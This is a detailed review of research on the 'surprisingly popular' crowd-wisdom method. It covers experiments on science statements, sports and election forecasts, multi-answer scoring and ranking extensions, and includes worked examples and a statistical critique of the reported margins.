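| Predicted average probability | 66% | 68% | 66.4% |

The actual vote for "true" is 80%, just above the predicted 77%, so SP wrongly picks "true". A majority vote and a simple average are wrong too. The confidence-based version compares 57% with 66.4% and correctly picks "false". Under meta-probability weighting, the two physicists have gaps of 63 points each, and the other eight people have gaps of 4 points each. The physicists therefore get 126 of the 158 points of weight, and the combined probability of "true" falls to 18%, or 2% after the final adjustment.

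The physicists' certainty decides the result, whether or not they are right. If two confident but mistaken people gave the same answers about a true statement, SP would be right and both modified methods would be wrong. A large gap shows that someone strongly disagrees with what she expects most people to say, which is a sign of knowledge only if people who disagree in this way usually have good evidence.

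### How well the weighting worked

Martinie and colleagues scored forecasts on a scale where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% earns 75. The score is 100 minus 100 times the average squared error, with probabilities written as numbers from 0 to 1. On the 500 science statements, the adjusted version of their method beat the alternatives by these margins:

| Alternative | Lead of meta-probability weighting, in points | 95% confidence interval |
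|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 6.64 | 5.61 to 7.63 |
| Simple average, also pushed outwards | 6.23 | 4.91 to 7.62 |
| Minimal pivoting | 4.21 | 3.37 to 4.98 |
| Minimal pivoting, also pushed outwards | 3.43 | 2.47 to 4.47 |

It also beat a method that estimates how much information forecasters share and corrects for the overlap, by 5.04 points (3.83 to 6.44).

The value a = 2.5 might have happened to suit their own method. To check, they kept 2.5 for their method and found the best value for each competitor, using the other 499 statements each time. Their method still beat the simple average by 5.79 points and minimal pivoting by 3.15.

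Most of the gain came from the harder statements. At the easiest level, the method was indistinguishable from a simple average pushed towards the extremes (the interval for the difference was −0.85 to 3.03 points), while at the hardest level it was 5.79 to 12.72 points better. SP's gain over the majority had shrunk at the hardest level, so the probabilities seem to hold useful information about hard questions that is not captured by counting votes.

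These scores are strong evidence for the broader claim that people's predictions about one another help identify who knows something. They don't test SP itself, which picks an answer without giving a probability.

Martinie and colleagues fixed a = 2.5 in advance, following earlier research, but they mention no preregistration. The two preregistered experiments in this literature, both in *Meta-Predictions Enhance Social Learning*, instead test whether people improve their own estimates after hearing what others think. The second experiment had 1,001 participants, and none of the messages they heard came from SP. People improved by 12.7 percentage points on average when they heard the view of whichever camp had better predicted the group, about 10 points more than people gained from hearing the group's average.

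### Questions without listed answers

All the tests so far gave respondents a statement to accept or reject. Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, let people write their own answers to questions about mathematics, the board game Go, general knowledge and the pronunciation of characters. Respondents also named an answer they thought other people might give. Naming an answer is easier than estimating percentages, and letting people write their own avoids suggesting a wrong one, as the capitals statements did.

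In one question, students had to say how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. Of 217 students, 134 said three, the ratio of the two circumferences, and only 16 correctly said four. The answer is four because the centre of the small circle travels along a path whose radius is the sum of the two radii, which is four times the small circle's own.

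Kong and colleagues assume that people who have worked out the right answer can often guess the common mistake, because many of them thought of it first. People who make the mistake are much less likely to think of the right answer. The method therefore counts how many people gave each pair of answer and prediction, such as answering "four" and predicting "three". It then tries to rank the answer above the prediction in the most common pairs, by choosing the ranking that maximises the sum of the squared counts of such pairs. On the circle question, this put "four" first. On another question, the method ranked the right answer first even though only 3 people gave it and 74 gave the same wrong answer.

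Across their four studies, Kong and colleagues report that the top-ranked answer was right much more often than the most popular one. But the circle and the 3-against-74 question are their most striking examples, and a method that can promote an answer with three supporters could also promote an unusual wrong answer. Their data can't show how SP would have done, since nobody predicted vote shares, but they do support SP's central assumption in a setting where the experimenters did not supply the tempting answer.

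## Can it predict future events?

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule has not convincingly beaten a majority vote at forecasting. Four studies tested it on a total of 1,047 football games, basketball games and elections. SP did slightly worse than the majority in the first study. It did slightly better in the other three, but the advantage was clear only among people who knew the subject, and even then it was small enough to be luck. In theory, SP should also work less well for forecasts because nobody knows the outcome yet, whereas some people do know the answer to a factual question such as the capital of Pennsylvania.

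### One season of American football

The first test covered all 256 regular-season games of the National Football League (NFL) in 2017–18. Lee, Danileiko and Vi reported it in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (2018). Every Wednesday they recruited 100 new workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them $1 each. For each of that week's games, the workers picked a winner, rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 5 (very high) and estimated what percentage of the other workers would pick the same team.

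The main analysis uses only the workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the NFL, between 12 and 33 people a week and 18 on average. Lee and colleagues chose this subgroup after seeing the data, partly because its members had been about as accurate as professional pundits. The researchers had posted the raw data before the games but had not fixed the analysis in advance, and they call their results exploratory.

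The study compared SP with the picks of 94 media experts and with Elo, a chess rating system that the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight adapted to football. Elo predicts winners from the teams' past results alone.

The paper reported that SP got 174 games right, more than any other method. Marcellin Martinie, one of the Melbourne researchers, then alerted the team to a coding error that had caused some of the analyses to use the wrong predictions and confidence ratings. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”*, by Lee, Danileiko and Vi, corrects the figure to 170, which puts SP behind both majority methods.

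| Method | Games right out of 256 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the self-rated experts | 172.5 | 67.4% |
| Majority of the media experts | 172.5 | 67.4% |
| SP, using the self-rated experts | 170 | 66.4% |
| Elo | 164.5 | 64.3% |

A tied prediction counts as half a game in these totals. The confidence-weighted vote got 169 games right even without credit for ties. Its results were nearly the same as SP's, and one was right and the other was not in only 23 games.

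After the correction, SP also does worse against individual pundits, beating 69 of the 94 media experts rather than the 87 first reported. The paper's abstract still includes the claim that SP outperformed all the alternatives, so readers who miss the corrigendum will get the wrong ranking.

SP did much worse with all 100 workers than with only the self-rated experts. Its total fell to the middle of the range for individual media experts, most of whom got between 155 and 175 games right. The results were also much less impressive when only the least knowledgeable workers were left out.

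### How often was SP right to overrule the majority?

The corrigendum counts the games that only one of the two methods predicted correctly, treating ties as errors. SP was right in about half of them, with 41 games against 39 for the majority of the self-rated experts. SP is two games ahead in this count but 2.5 games behind in the totals. The difference comes from nine games in which the self-rated experts split evenly, for which the majority gets 4.5 points in the totals and none in this count.

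In each of the 39 games, SP wrongly overturned the majority. The 41 include at least one of the tied games (the Minnesota Vikings against the New Orleans Saints), where SP had no majority to overturn, so SP made between 32 and 40 correct reversals. It overturned the majority in 71 to 79 games, more than a quarter of the season, and was right in 45% to 51% of them. On the Melbourne capitals, at least 77% of SP's reversals were correct.

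The game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers was a false reversal. Among the self-rated experts, 22% picked the Browns, and most of the others were highly confident that the Steelers would win. But the group expected only 20% to pick the Browns. This made the Browns surprisingly popular, so SP predicted that they would win, but the Steelers won.

SP treats a two-point surprise the same as a twenty-point one. In a group of at most 33 people, each vote is worth at least three points, so SP would probably have picked the Steelers if one Browns supporter had switched sides. These workers also predicted each other's picks poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between predicted and actual agreement. Errors in those predictions could easily produce a two-point gap even if the Browns supporters had no special knowledge.

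When the Seattle Seahawks played the Philadelphia Eagles, the group expected 34% to pick the Seahawks, but 42% did. SP therefore picked the Seahawks, who won. Lee and colleagues found that SP's picks generally became more accurate as the gap between the actual and expected percentages widened, although they estimate that accuracy levels off at about 73%.

The majority was right in about three quarters of the games where SP agreed with it, but in only about half of those where SP disagreed. A disagreement was therefore a reason to trust the majority less, but not to back the other team. The difference in accuracy may be partly because SP overturns close votes more easily, and close votes tend to be about evenly matched teams.

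### Three preregistered studies

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) examined whether SP works for forecasting and whether it needs experts. They preregistered their plans, including how they would select the experts. They asked participants to rate their own knowledge and also gave them a knowledge test.

In the first study, psychology students predicted 216 NFL games from the 2018 season for course credit. Between 121 and 161 students took part each week. The tested experts were the 46 students who scored best on a football quiz, roughly the top fifth.

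The second study covered 110 races in the US midterm elections of November 2018: 33 for the Senate, 36 for governor and 41 for the House of Representatives, which the researchers chose because they were prominent and competitive. Five days before the vote, 309 Mechanical Turk workers each predicted 25 of these races. The researchers again planned to treat the top fifth on a quiz as experts, but 116 people answered all 14 questions correctly, so all 116 counted as experts.

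For the third study, Rutchick and colleagues recruited basketball followers from two Reddit forums, one on the National Basketball Association (NBA) and one on sports betting, along with some students of sport psychology. They predicted 465 NBA games from January 2019 onwards. On a 19-question quiz, these participants averaged 12.6 right answers, while ordinary students and Mechanical Turk workers averaged fewer than four. The researchers therefore treated the whole group as knowledgeable, although their registered plan was to analyse expert subgroups. They describe the study as somewhat exploratory.

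| Study and respondents | Majority | Confidence-weighted vote | SP | SP's lead over the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, everyone | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | −5.5 games |
| NFL, tested experts | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | +2.5 games |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | +1 race |
| Elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% | −6 races |
| Elections, tested experts | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | +3.5 races |
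| NBA, everyone | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | +6.5 games |

SP ranked first among the three methods in both groups of tested experts and among the basketball followers. It ranked last among the football students as a whole and among the people who merely called themselves political experts.

FiveThirtyEight's published forecasts beat SP in every study, even when SP used only the tested experts. They were right on 62.0% of the football games, 86.4% of the elections and 68.2% of the basketball games. The majority opinion among media experts was more accurate on football, at 65.0%.

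### Are the margins more than luck?

These studies are too small to show whether the rule can predict future events. Rutchick and colleagues preregistered significance tests for the elections but moved them to a supplement because the tests had "extremely low sensitivity", meaning that they would probably miss a real difference between the methods.

As in a sign test, comparing two methods depends only on the contests where they disagree. If two equally good methods disagree on n contests, the difference between their totals of correct predictions has a standard deviation of √n. By the usual standard, a lead must be about 2√n to be statistically significant.

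In the season that Lee and colleagues studied, SP and the majority disagreed on about 75 games, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of nearly nine games. SP's deficit of 2.5 games is therefore no evidence that it is worse than the majority. Its lead of 5.5 games over Elo is also no evidence that it is better than Elo, since SP and Elo disagreed even more often.

SP and the majority may have disagreed less often in the later studies, because the groups were mostly larger. The table below gives the standard deviation if they disagreed as often as in the first study (28% of contests) and if they disagreed only a third as often.

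| Knowledgeable group | SP's lead | Standard deviation if they disagreed on 28% | Standard deviation if they disagreed on 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, tested experts | 2.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Elections, tested experts | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| NBA, everyone | 6.5 | 11.4 | 6.6 |

No lead comes close to two standard deviations on either assumption. The largest lead, in basketball, would reach that threshold only if the two methods had disagreed on about ten of the 465 games.

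Pooling the three groups slightly strengthens the evidence for SP. It made 534 correct predictions out of 791 (67.5%), against 521.5 (65.9%) for the majority. This lead of 12.5 is still only about one and a half standard deviations on the more generous assumption, and adding the first football season cuts it to 10. SP beat the majority in all three knowledgeable groups, but that would happen one time in eight if the two methods were equally good.

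Even this calculation overstates the strength of the election result, because it treats the races as independent. If one party does better than expected across the country, it wins many of the close races, and a method that leans towards that party gets all of those right.

Rutchick and colleagues use betting to argue that small differences in accuracy can still matter. They calculate that someone who bet $100 on every contest in the three studies would have made $2,300 more by following SP's picks from the knowledgeable groups than by following the next-best method. The calculation assumes that every bet had the same odds, a stake of $110 to win $100. Bookmakers normally offer those odds on whether a team will beat a handicap set to make both sides about equally attractive. But the respondents were picking outright winners, and a bet on a strong favourite to win outright pays much less.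 The $2,300 therefore expresses a lead of 12.5 contests in dollars and doesn't show that SP could make money.

### Does SP need experts?

Restricting the group to tested experts helped SP more than it helped the majority. SP gained 19 games in the football study and three races in the elections, while the majority gained 11 games and half a race. Rutchick and colleagues expected this because people who know a subject should also have a better idea of what others know about it, and SP uses both kinds of knowledge while a majority vote uses only the first. This explanation is plausible, but the extra gains are about as small as the leads above, so they could also be luck.

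Limiting SP to self-rated experts gave mixed results. In the first football study, SP did much better with them than with all the workers. In the elections it did worse, getting 79 races right with self-rated experts compared with 88 with everyone. With tested experts, it got 91 right.

Individually, the self-rated experts predicted the elections slightly better than the experts identified by a quiz, with 68.2% of their predictions right compared with 67.0%. SP probably did poorly with the self-rated experts because there were only 32 of them, not because they had overrated their expertise. Each person predicted 25 of the 110 races, so SP had about seven self-rated experts' opinions per race, against about 26 from the tested experts. The other two studies can't settle the question because they had too few self-rated experts to analyse.

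Motivation may also have affected the results. The students and the election forecasters earned nothing extra for being right. The basketball followers competed each week for two $10 gift cards, one for the best predictions of the games and one for the best predictions of what the others would say. SP had its largest lead among the basketball followers, but the groups differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the prizes.

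### Why there may be nothing for a minority to know

Some people already know the answer to a question about a state capital, but nobody can know the result of a future game. People can know useful things about it, such as which team is stronger and who is injured, but most of this is public, and much depends on what happens on the day. The football version of Elo gave its predicted winners a 67% chance on average and rarely more than 80%. These probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, so its predictions could be expected to be wrong in about one game in three.

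College basketball forecasts suggest how little room this leaves for improvement. The reanalysis of the Melbourne data also covered forecasts of 120 early-round tournament games from 2014 to 2016. Always backing the betting favourite would have produced 27 errors. A majority vote made 30, and six other ways of combining the forecasts made between 29 and 31. SP was not one of the six, but several of them also used people's predictions about one another.

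Accurate predictions about the group were also a weaker sign of knowledge in this data set. People whose predictions were one percentage point more accurate were 0.22 points more likely to have picked the winner, compared with 0.81 points on the questions about capitals. People's confidence was a better guide to who was right than the accuracy of their predictions.

Uncertainty about the result also undermines the theory behind SP. The proof for two answers depends on the right answer getting more votes than it would if it were false. Before a game, fans' votes can reflect the teams' form but not chance events during play. If a team could win or lose after the same preparation, the votes will be the same in both cases.

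An invented example shows how this can make SP go wrong even with an unlimited number of ideal respondents. A home team is in good form half the time, middling form a quarter of the time and poor form a quarter of the time. Its chances of winning are 90%, 60% and 30% respectively. Each fan has heard either good or bad news about the team. The share who have heard good news is also 90%, 60% or 30%, depending on the team's form.

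By Bayes' rule, fans who have heard good news believe there is a 2/3 chance that the team is in good form, a 2/9 chance that it is in middling form and a 1/9 chance that it is in poor form. They therefore give the team a 77% chance of winning and vote for it. They also expect 77% of fans to vote for it, because the vote shares in this example are the same as the chances of winning. Fans who have heard bad news put both figures at 48%, so they vote for the visitors.

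| Form of the home team | Actual vote for the home team | Predicted vote | Majority picks | SP picks | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that SP is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 74% | home | home | 90% | 90% |
| Middling | 60% | 65% | home | visitors | 60% | 40% |
| Poor | 30% | 57% | visitors | visitors | 70% | 70% |

When the team is in middling form, it gets fewer votes than the fans predicted, so SP picks the visitors. The team is still more likely to win than to lose, even though the low vote correctly indicates that its form is worse than people expected. Over many games, SP would be right 72.5% of the time and the majority 77.5%.

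For uncertain questions, the original paper suggests wording like "given current evidence". Asking the fans which team is more likely to win given current evidence would not change their votes or predictions, so SP would make the same mistake.

SP would do better with other numbers. Suppose most fans back a famous team on its reputation, while a few have heard that its best player is secretly injured. As in the Philadelphia question, a minority knows something that most people don't. If the injury makes the team likely to lose, and enough of the fans who know about it vote against the team, it will get fewer votes than people predicted and SP will correctly pick its opponent.

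Lee and colleagues say the key question is whether, and how often, such minorities exist in forecasting. They think the ideal test would ask media experts to predict one another's picks before seeing them. By 2026, nobody seems to have run that test or published any later test of SP itself on future events. Martinie and colleagues present their weighting method as a way to improve forecasts, but they tested it on the school science statements, not on future events.

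## Does it work with more than two answers, or for rankings?

In its simple form, the surprisingly popular (SP) rule doesn't work for either, because it provides no way to choose when several answers are more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues proposed a score for such questions, the prediction-normalised vote, but it requires more from respondents and depends on a stricter assumption, and they never used it in their own experiments. Versions for rankings and for open-ended answers have beaten ordinary voting, but the ranking studies relied on known answers in ways that a real user could not.

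### Why the simple rule breaks

Suppose a question has three possible answers, with these votes and average predictions:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference in points | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | −15 | 0.77 |
| B | 30% | 22% | +8 | 1.36 |
| C | 20% | 13% | +7 | 1.54 |

B and C are both more popular than predicted. The rule selects B if we use the largest difference between actual and predicted popularity, and C if we use the largest ratio.

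Prelec and colleagues show that the right answer should still get a larger share of the votes than predicted if ideal respondents vote by suitable cut-offs. That would rule out A, but it doesn't help choose between B and C.

### The prediction-normalised vote

Their solution is to give each answer k a score and pick the answer with the highest one:

V(k) = f(k) × Σᵢ [g(i|k) ÷ g(k|i)]

Here f(k) is the share of respondents who vote for k, and g(i|k) is the average share that k's voters predict for answer i. The sum includes every answer i. When i is k itself, the ratio is 1.

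So calculating the score requires knowing who made each prediction, not just the overall averages. The two invented panels below have the same votes and the same average predictions as the table above, but different winners.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A voters' predictions for A, B and C | 75%, 16%, 9% | 78%, 10%, 12% |
| B voters' predictions | 55%, 36%, 9% | 42%, 48%, 10% |
| C voters' predictions | 55%, 16%, 29% | 67%, 13%, 20% |
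| Average prediction | 65%, 22%, 13% | 65%, 22%, 13% |
| V(A) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| V(B) | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| V(C) | 1.78 | 1.58 |

In panel 1, for example, V(C) is 0.20 × (55/9 + 16/9 + 1) = 1.78.

For ideal respondents, V(k) is k's actual share of the vote divided by the share expected before anyone had private evidence. By Bayes' rule, g(i|k) ÷ g(k|i) equals the expected share of i divided by the expected share of k. Adding up these ratios over all answers i gives 1 divided by the expected share of k. In panel 1, the expected shares of B and C were 20% and 11%. In panel 2 they were about 17% and 13%, which is why B does better there.

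The average prediction is a poor substitute for this expected share because it includes predictions from people who have already seen evidence. In panel 2, B's voters predict that 48% will vote for B, which raises B's average prediction and makes its result look less surprising than it is.

By Bayes' rule, V(k) also equals the probability that k's voters give to the true answer, divided by the prior probability of that answer. The prior is the same for everyone, so the answer with the highest score is the one whose voters give the true answer the highest probability. The analyst can identify these voters without knowing which answer is true.

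In the Philadelphia model, V is 2 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes". The true answer, "no", had a prior probability of 5/12. The no voters give it a probability of 5/6, which is twice the prior, and the yes voters give it 1/3, which is 0.8 times the prior. With two answers, the score and the simple rule always give the same answer, even if the respondents are not ideal.

### When the best-informed voters choose a wrong answer

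Prelec and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that the right answer has the highest prediction-normalised vote in an infinite group if two conditions hold. First, there must be as many kinds of evidence as answers, with each kind leading to a vote for a different answer. Second, those who vote for an answer must give it a higher probability than the voters for any other answer do. Without the second condition, the people who believe most strongly in the right answer might vote for something else, so finding them wouldn't help.

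With two answers, the comparison between voters holds automatically if everyone uses the same cut-off. With three it can fail, as Prelec and colleagues show with this set of beliefs:

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voters | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| B voters | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| C voters | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Everyone here votes for the answer they consider most likely. The B voters have evidence that rules out C, which makes both A and B more likely, so they give A a higher probability than the A voters do. The method is right if B or C is true, but if A is true, it gives B the highest score, however many people respond.

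For example, suppose each kind of evidence was equally common beforehand. If A is true, about 38% vote for A, 43% for B and 19% for C. The scores are 1.14, 1.29 and 0.57, so B wins, and it also has the most votes.

This problem could easily arise in practice, because people often know enough to eliminate one option without knowing which of the others is right. The condition is also easy to mistake for a weaker one. The 2026 version of *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* explains it to mean that voters consider their own answer the most likely. All three groups in the table do that, and the method still fails.

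### When nobody votes for the right answer

A different problem arises when there are more answers than kinds of evidence. Prelec and colleagues give an example in which one of three equally likely coins is tossed. Coin A lands heads two times in three, coin B lands tails two times in three, and coin C is fair. Each person sees one toss and has to say which coin it is.

Those who see heads give A a probability of 4/9, B 2/9 and C 1/3, so they vote for A. Those who see tails vote for B. Nobody votes for C, so a rule that chooses only among answers that received votes cannot pick C, even when C is right.

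The solution is to collect evidence and beliefs separately. Each person reports their toss, the probabilities they give to the three coins, and how they expect other people's tosses to come out. The analyst can use the probabilities and predictions to calculate how often each coin should land heads. If half the reported tosses are heads, the coin must be C.

Prelec and colleagues say the same approach works for any number of answers and kinds of evidence. But Prelec and McCoy acknowledge in *General identifiability of possible world models for crowd wisdom* (2022) that the original paper supported this only with an example, not a formal proof. The approach also needs evidence that people can report in standard categories, which is simple for a coin toss but much harder for whatever makes a gallery manager think a painting is expensive.

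### A method that uses probabilities

Chen and colleagues have a method that works for any finite number of answers and doesn't require people to describe their evidence. With three answers, it works as follows.

1. Ask everyone how likely each answer is, and average the probabilities.
2. Choose three people with sufficiently different beliefs.
3. Ask each of them what they expect the group's average probabilities to be.
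4. Use their replies to work out what the average would be if A were true, if B were true and if C were true.
5. Pick the answer whose calculated average is closest to the actual one.

Step 4 is possible because each person's expectation is an average of the three unknown averages, weighted by that person's own probabilities, so three people give three equations for the three unknowns.

The method can handle the beliefs that defeat the prediction-normalised vote. Take the same example, again with equally common kinds of evidence, and look only at the group's average probability for A. Call it x if A is true, y if B is true and z if C is true. An ideal A voter expects it to be 34.7%, a B voter 37.7% and a C voter 32.6%, so

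0.40x + 0.30y + 0.30z = 34.7

0.45x + 0.55y = 37.7

0.20x + 0.30y + 0.50z = 32.6

With unrounded figures, the solution is x = 38.3, y = 37.2 and z = 27.5. If A is true, the actual average is 38.3%, which matches x.

But x and y are only about one point apart, so small errors in the replies matter a lot. If the three people round their expectations to 35%, 38% and 33%, x and y both come out as 38, and the average probability for A no longer distinguishes A from B. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating x and y with a linear regression, which can use predictions from many people.

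Their method requires that most people's evidence be nearly independent given the true answer, and that the group's average probabilities differ depending on which answer is true. There must also be at least as many independent sets of beliefs as answers. The coin example fails this condition because there are only two kinds of respondent for three coins. The method would work there if each person saw two tosses.

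Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people placed NFTs (digital collectibles whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain) in price ranges. They report that their method was more accurate than both a majority vote and SP. Such comparisons are rare for questions with more than two answers, but this one was run by the method's inventors.

### What respondents have to provide

For a true/false question, each respondent only has to predict one percentage. With four possible answers, each respondent has to divide 100% among them, and the analyst needs a table of 16 average predictions, one for each combination of a respondent's own answer and a predicted answer.

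Perhaps for this reason, the original experiments avoided the problem. Respondents in the art study chose among four price bands but predicted only the share of people who would choose a price above $30,000. The prediction-normalised vote needs a prediction for each band, so the study could not test it.

Each row of the table comes only from the people who voted for that answer. If an answer is rare, its row may depend on one or two people. Suppose that in a panel of 20, 12 people vote for A, seven for B and one for C. The C voter predicts 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. The result then depends on how small a share the others predict for C:

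| | Others predict 1% for C | Others predict 5% for C |
|---|---|---|
| A voters' predictions for A, B and C | 65%, 34%, 1% | 63%, 32%, 5% |
| B voters' predictions | 55%, 44%, 1% | 53%, 42%, 5% |
| V(A) | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| V(B) | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| V(C) | 4.55 | 0.95 |

An unusual answer, C, either wins easily with a single vote or comes last. Few people can predict whether 1% or 5% of a group will choose such an answer, and one vote in a panel of 20 is 5%.

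Predictions of zero cause a worse problem. If the C voter predicts 0% for B while the B voters predict 1% for C, calculating V(B) means dividing 1% by zero. Prelec and colleagues explain only how to treat zero divided by zero. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number might decide the winner.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

The rule is much harder to apply to rankings because every possible order counts as a separate answer. Four items have 24 possible orders and five have 120, which is too many for anyone to sensibly predict what share of a group will choose each one.

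*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal, Shah and Shi, first released in 2021, journal version August 2026) avoids this by comparing two items at a time. Four items make only six pairs, and each pair is a question with two answers, so the simple rule can settle it.

Respondents predict an order, not percentages, so the researchers convert each prediction into a percentage using two fixed numbers. In their illustration, someone who expects most people to put item b first counts as predicting 35% for item a if they put a first themselves, and 40% if they put b first. If everyone expects b to come first, a wins when more than about 38% of respondents put it first.

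The six results don't always form a ranking, since a could beat b, b beat c, and c beat a. To choose the top item, the researchers take the one that wins the most pairs and break ties at random.

Their two-item example shows how the prediction-normalised vote works. The printed version contains slips, so the figures below are recalculated from its assumptions. The prior probability that a belongs above b is 40%. If a does belong above b, 40% of people will vote for that order. If it doesn't, 30% will. The true order is a above b.

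| | Those who vote for a above b | Those who vote for b above a |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 40% | 60% |
| Their probability that a is above b | 47.1% | 36.4% |
| Their predicted vote for a above b | 34.7% | 33.6% |
| Score of the order they vote for | 0.4 × (1 + 0.653/0.336) = 1.18 | 0.6 × (1 + 0.336/0.653) = 0.91 |

The majority is wrong, but the score gives the right order. The simple rule does too, because a above b gets 40% of the vote, more than the average prediction of 34.1%. The printed version swaps the two probabilities held by those who vote for b above a, and at one point it has 0.3 and 0.7 instead of the vote shares 0.4 and 0.6, but its final scores are correct.

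The gap in this example is only six points. With 20 ideal respondents, about the number who answered each question in the experiment, chance alone would make SP choose the wrong order a quarter of the time.

### The experiment with four items

The researchers recruited 720 workers on Mechanical Turk to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. They wrote 20 questions for each subject. Each question used four items from the subject's top 50, spaced six places apart in the full list.

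They compared six ways of asking, with 20 responses to each question in each format. For the population questions, the formats were:

| Format | What respondents answer | What they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Top-None | the most populous country | nothing |
| Top-Top | the most populous country | the most common answer |
| Top-Rank | the most populous country | the order of the four answers, from most to least common |
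| Rank-None | the order of all four countries | nothing |
| Rank-Top | the order of all four countries | the most common first choice |
| Rank-Rank | the order of all four countries | the most common order |

The study measured how often a method chose the wrong top item, which random guessing would do 75% of the time. It also measured the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs in the wrong order. Random guessing gets three of the six pairs wrong on average.

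Individual votes and predictions were about as inaccurate as random guesses on both measures. Combining them with SP gave significantly fewer errors, and more detailed predictions generally helped. The best format was Rank-Rank. Averaged over the three subjects, SP with this format beat all six standard voting rules in the comparison, both at choosing the top item and on the full ranking, even though the standard rules used three times as many votes, drawn from all three Rank formats.

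The results were weakest for paintings, which the researchers considered the hardest subject. SP with Rank-Rank beat every standard rule on both the full ranking and the top item for countries and films, but only on the full ranking for paintings. Asking for predictions also reduced errors less consistently for paintings than for the other two subjects.

If there is time to ask for only one full ranking, these results suggest using it for the prediction. Top-Rank was significantly more accurate than Rank-Top, although respondents spent about the same time on both and found them similarly difficult.

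One reason to be cautious about SP's lead is that the workers were not especially attentive. A final quiz asked them which option they had just chosen or ranked first, and nearly a fifth failed it despite a 50-cent bonus for getting it right. Their inattention affected every method, but it may help explain why the individual votes were so poor.

The larger concern is that SP was tuned on questions with known answers. For each format, the researchers tried 289 combinations of the two conversion numbers on 15 questions and kept the combination that worked best. They say they reserved the other 45 questions for testing, but according to a footnote, SP's reported errors are averages over all 60. If so, a quarter of the test questions had also been used to tune the method. Two numbers can't be tuned very closely to 15 questions, so this probably doesn't explain the whole lead. But anyone using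 the method would need similar questions with known answers, which the original rule doesn't require.

### Longer lists

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan extended the method to lists of 36 items in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024). They showed 432 Mechanical Turk workers five items at a time, again using countries, films and paintings, and collected 16 responses to each question. They combined the answers in two ways.

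- Partial-SP uses SP to put each set of five in order, then merges these short rankings with an ordinary voting rule.
- Aggregated-SP merges the votes first, then uses SP on each pair of items.

Partial-SP was significantly better than Aggregated-SP, probably because it corrects mistakes within each set of five before they can spread to the full list. Both methods beat the standard voting rules, except that Aggregated-SP only matched the Schulze method. Partial-SP's lead was particularly large on paintings, the subject on which the four-item method had done worst.

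Respondents didn't have to rank every item for the method to work. In one format, they picked the two highest items out of five, in no particular order, and predicted which pair other people would pick. With Partial-SP, this format was not significantly worse than asking for complete rankings.

The design again used the correct answers, since each set of five contained items exactly six places apart in the true ranking, such as numbers 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25. The 12 resulting sets split the items into six separate groups of six, with no comparisons between groups. Numbers 1 and 2, for example, are never compared, even indirectly.

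This makes the full ranking easier to recover. Each chain has one item from the true top six, one from the next six, and so on. If every comparison within the chains is right, a voting rule that scores items by their wins and losses will put all 36 items in the correct group of six without comparing any items across chains. Even if the order inside each group were random, about 585 of the 630 pairs would be right. All the methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is informative, but someone who doesn't already know the ranking couldn't choose the sets this way and should expect lower accuracy.

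Hosseini and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which a few experts give rankings close to the truth and everyone else gives noisier ones. They estimated that fewer than 20% of the workers were experts. The experts' predictions of other people's answers were further from the truth than their own votes, as one would expect if they knew that others would be wrong.

Their theoretical guarantee requires a number of responses that grows with the number of possible orders, which is 120 for a set of five. For 95% certainty about one such set, the formula gives nearly 2,000 responses even under the most favourable values, whereas the experiment had 16. That many responses would be enough but may not be necessary, so the guarantee doesn't contradict the good results, but it doesn't explain them either. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) studies the same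 two-stage approach of ordering small sets and then merging them.

### Open-ended answers

Kong and colleagues' method asks respondents for their own answer and for an answer that others might give, so it doesn't need percentages. It also produced the clearest gains on questions with many possible answers. The table compares it with taking the most common answer.

| Study | Questions | Most common answer right | Top-ranked answer right |
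|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 24 | 29 |
| Go | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 35 | 41 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 34 | 36 |
| Total | 152 | 116 | 134 |

The method reduced the number of errors from 36 to 18. Even if it corrected all 36 errors and introduced 18 new ones, the least favourable case consistent with these totals, a sign test would give a P value of about .02. The gain was smallest for pronunciation, at two questions out of 43.

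One of the mathematics questions had a long list of answers. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and the rest are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. The probability that it really was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 ÷ (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%. Most people forget how rare blue taxis are and say 80%. The method ranked 41% first, followed by 50%, 80%, 12%, 15% and 20%.

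People who answered 41% often predicted that others would say 80%, but unlike the people who answered 80%, they didn't foresee the answers 12% and 20%. So the best-informed respondents could predict the most tempting mistake but not every mistake. The prediction-normalised vote would have required them to estimate the share of people who would make each one.

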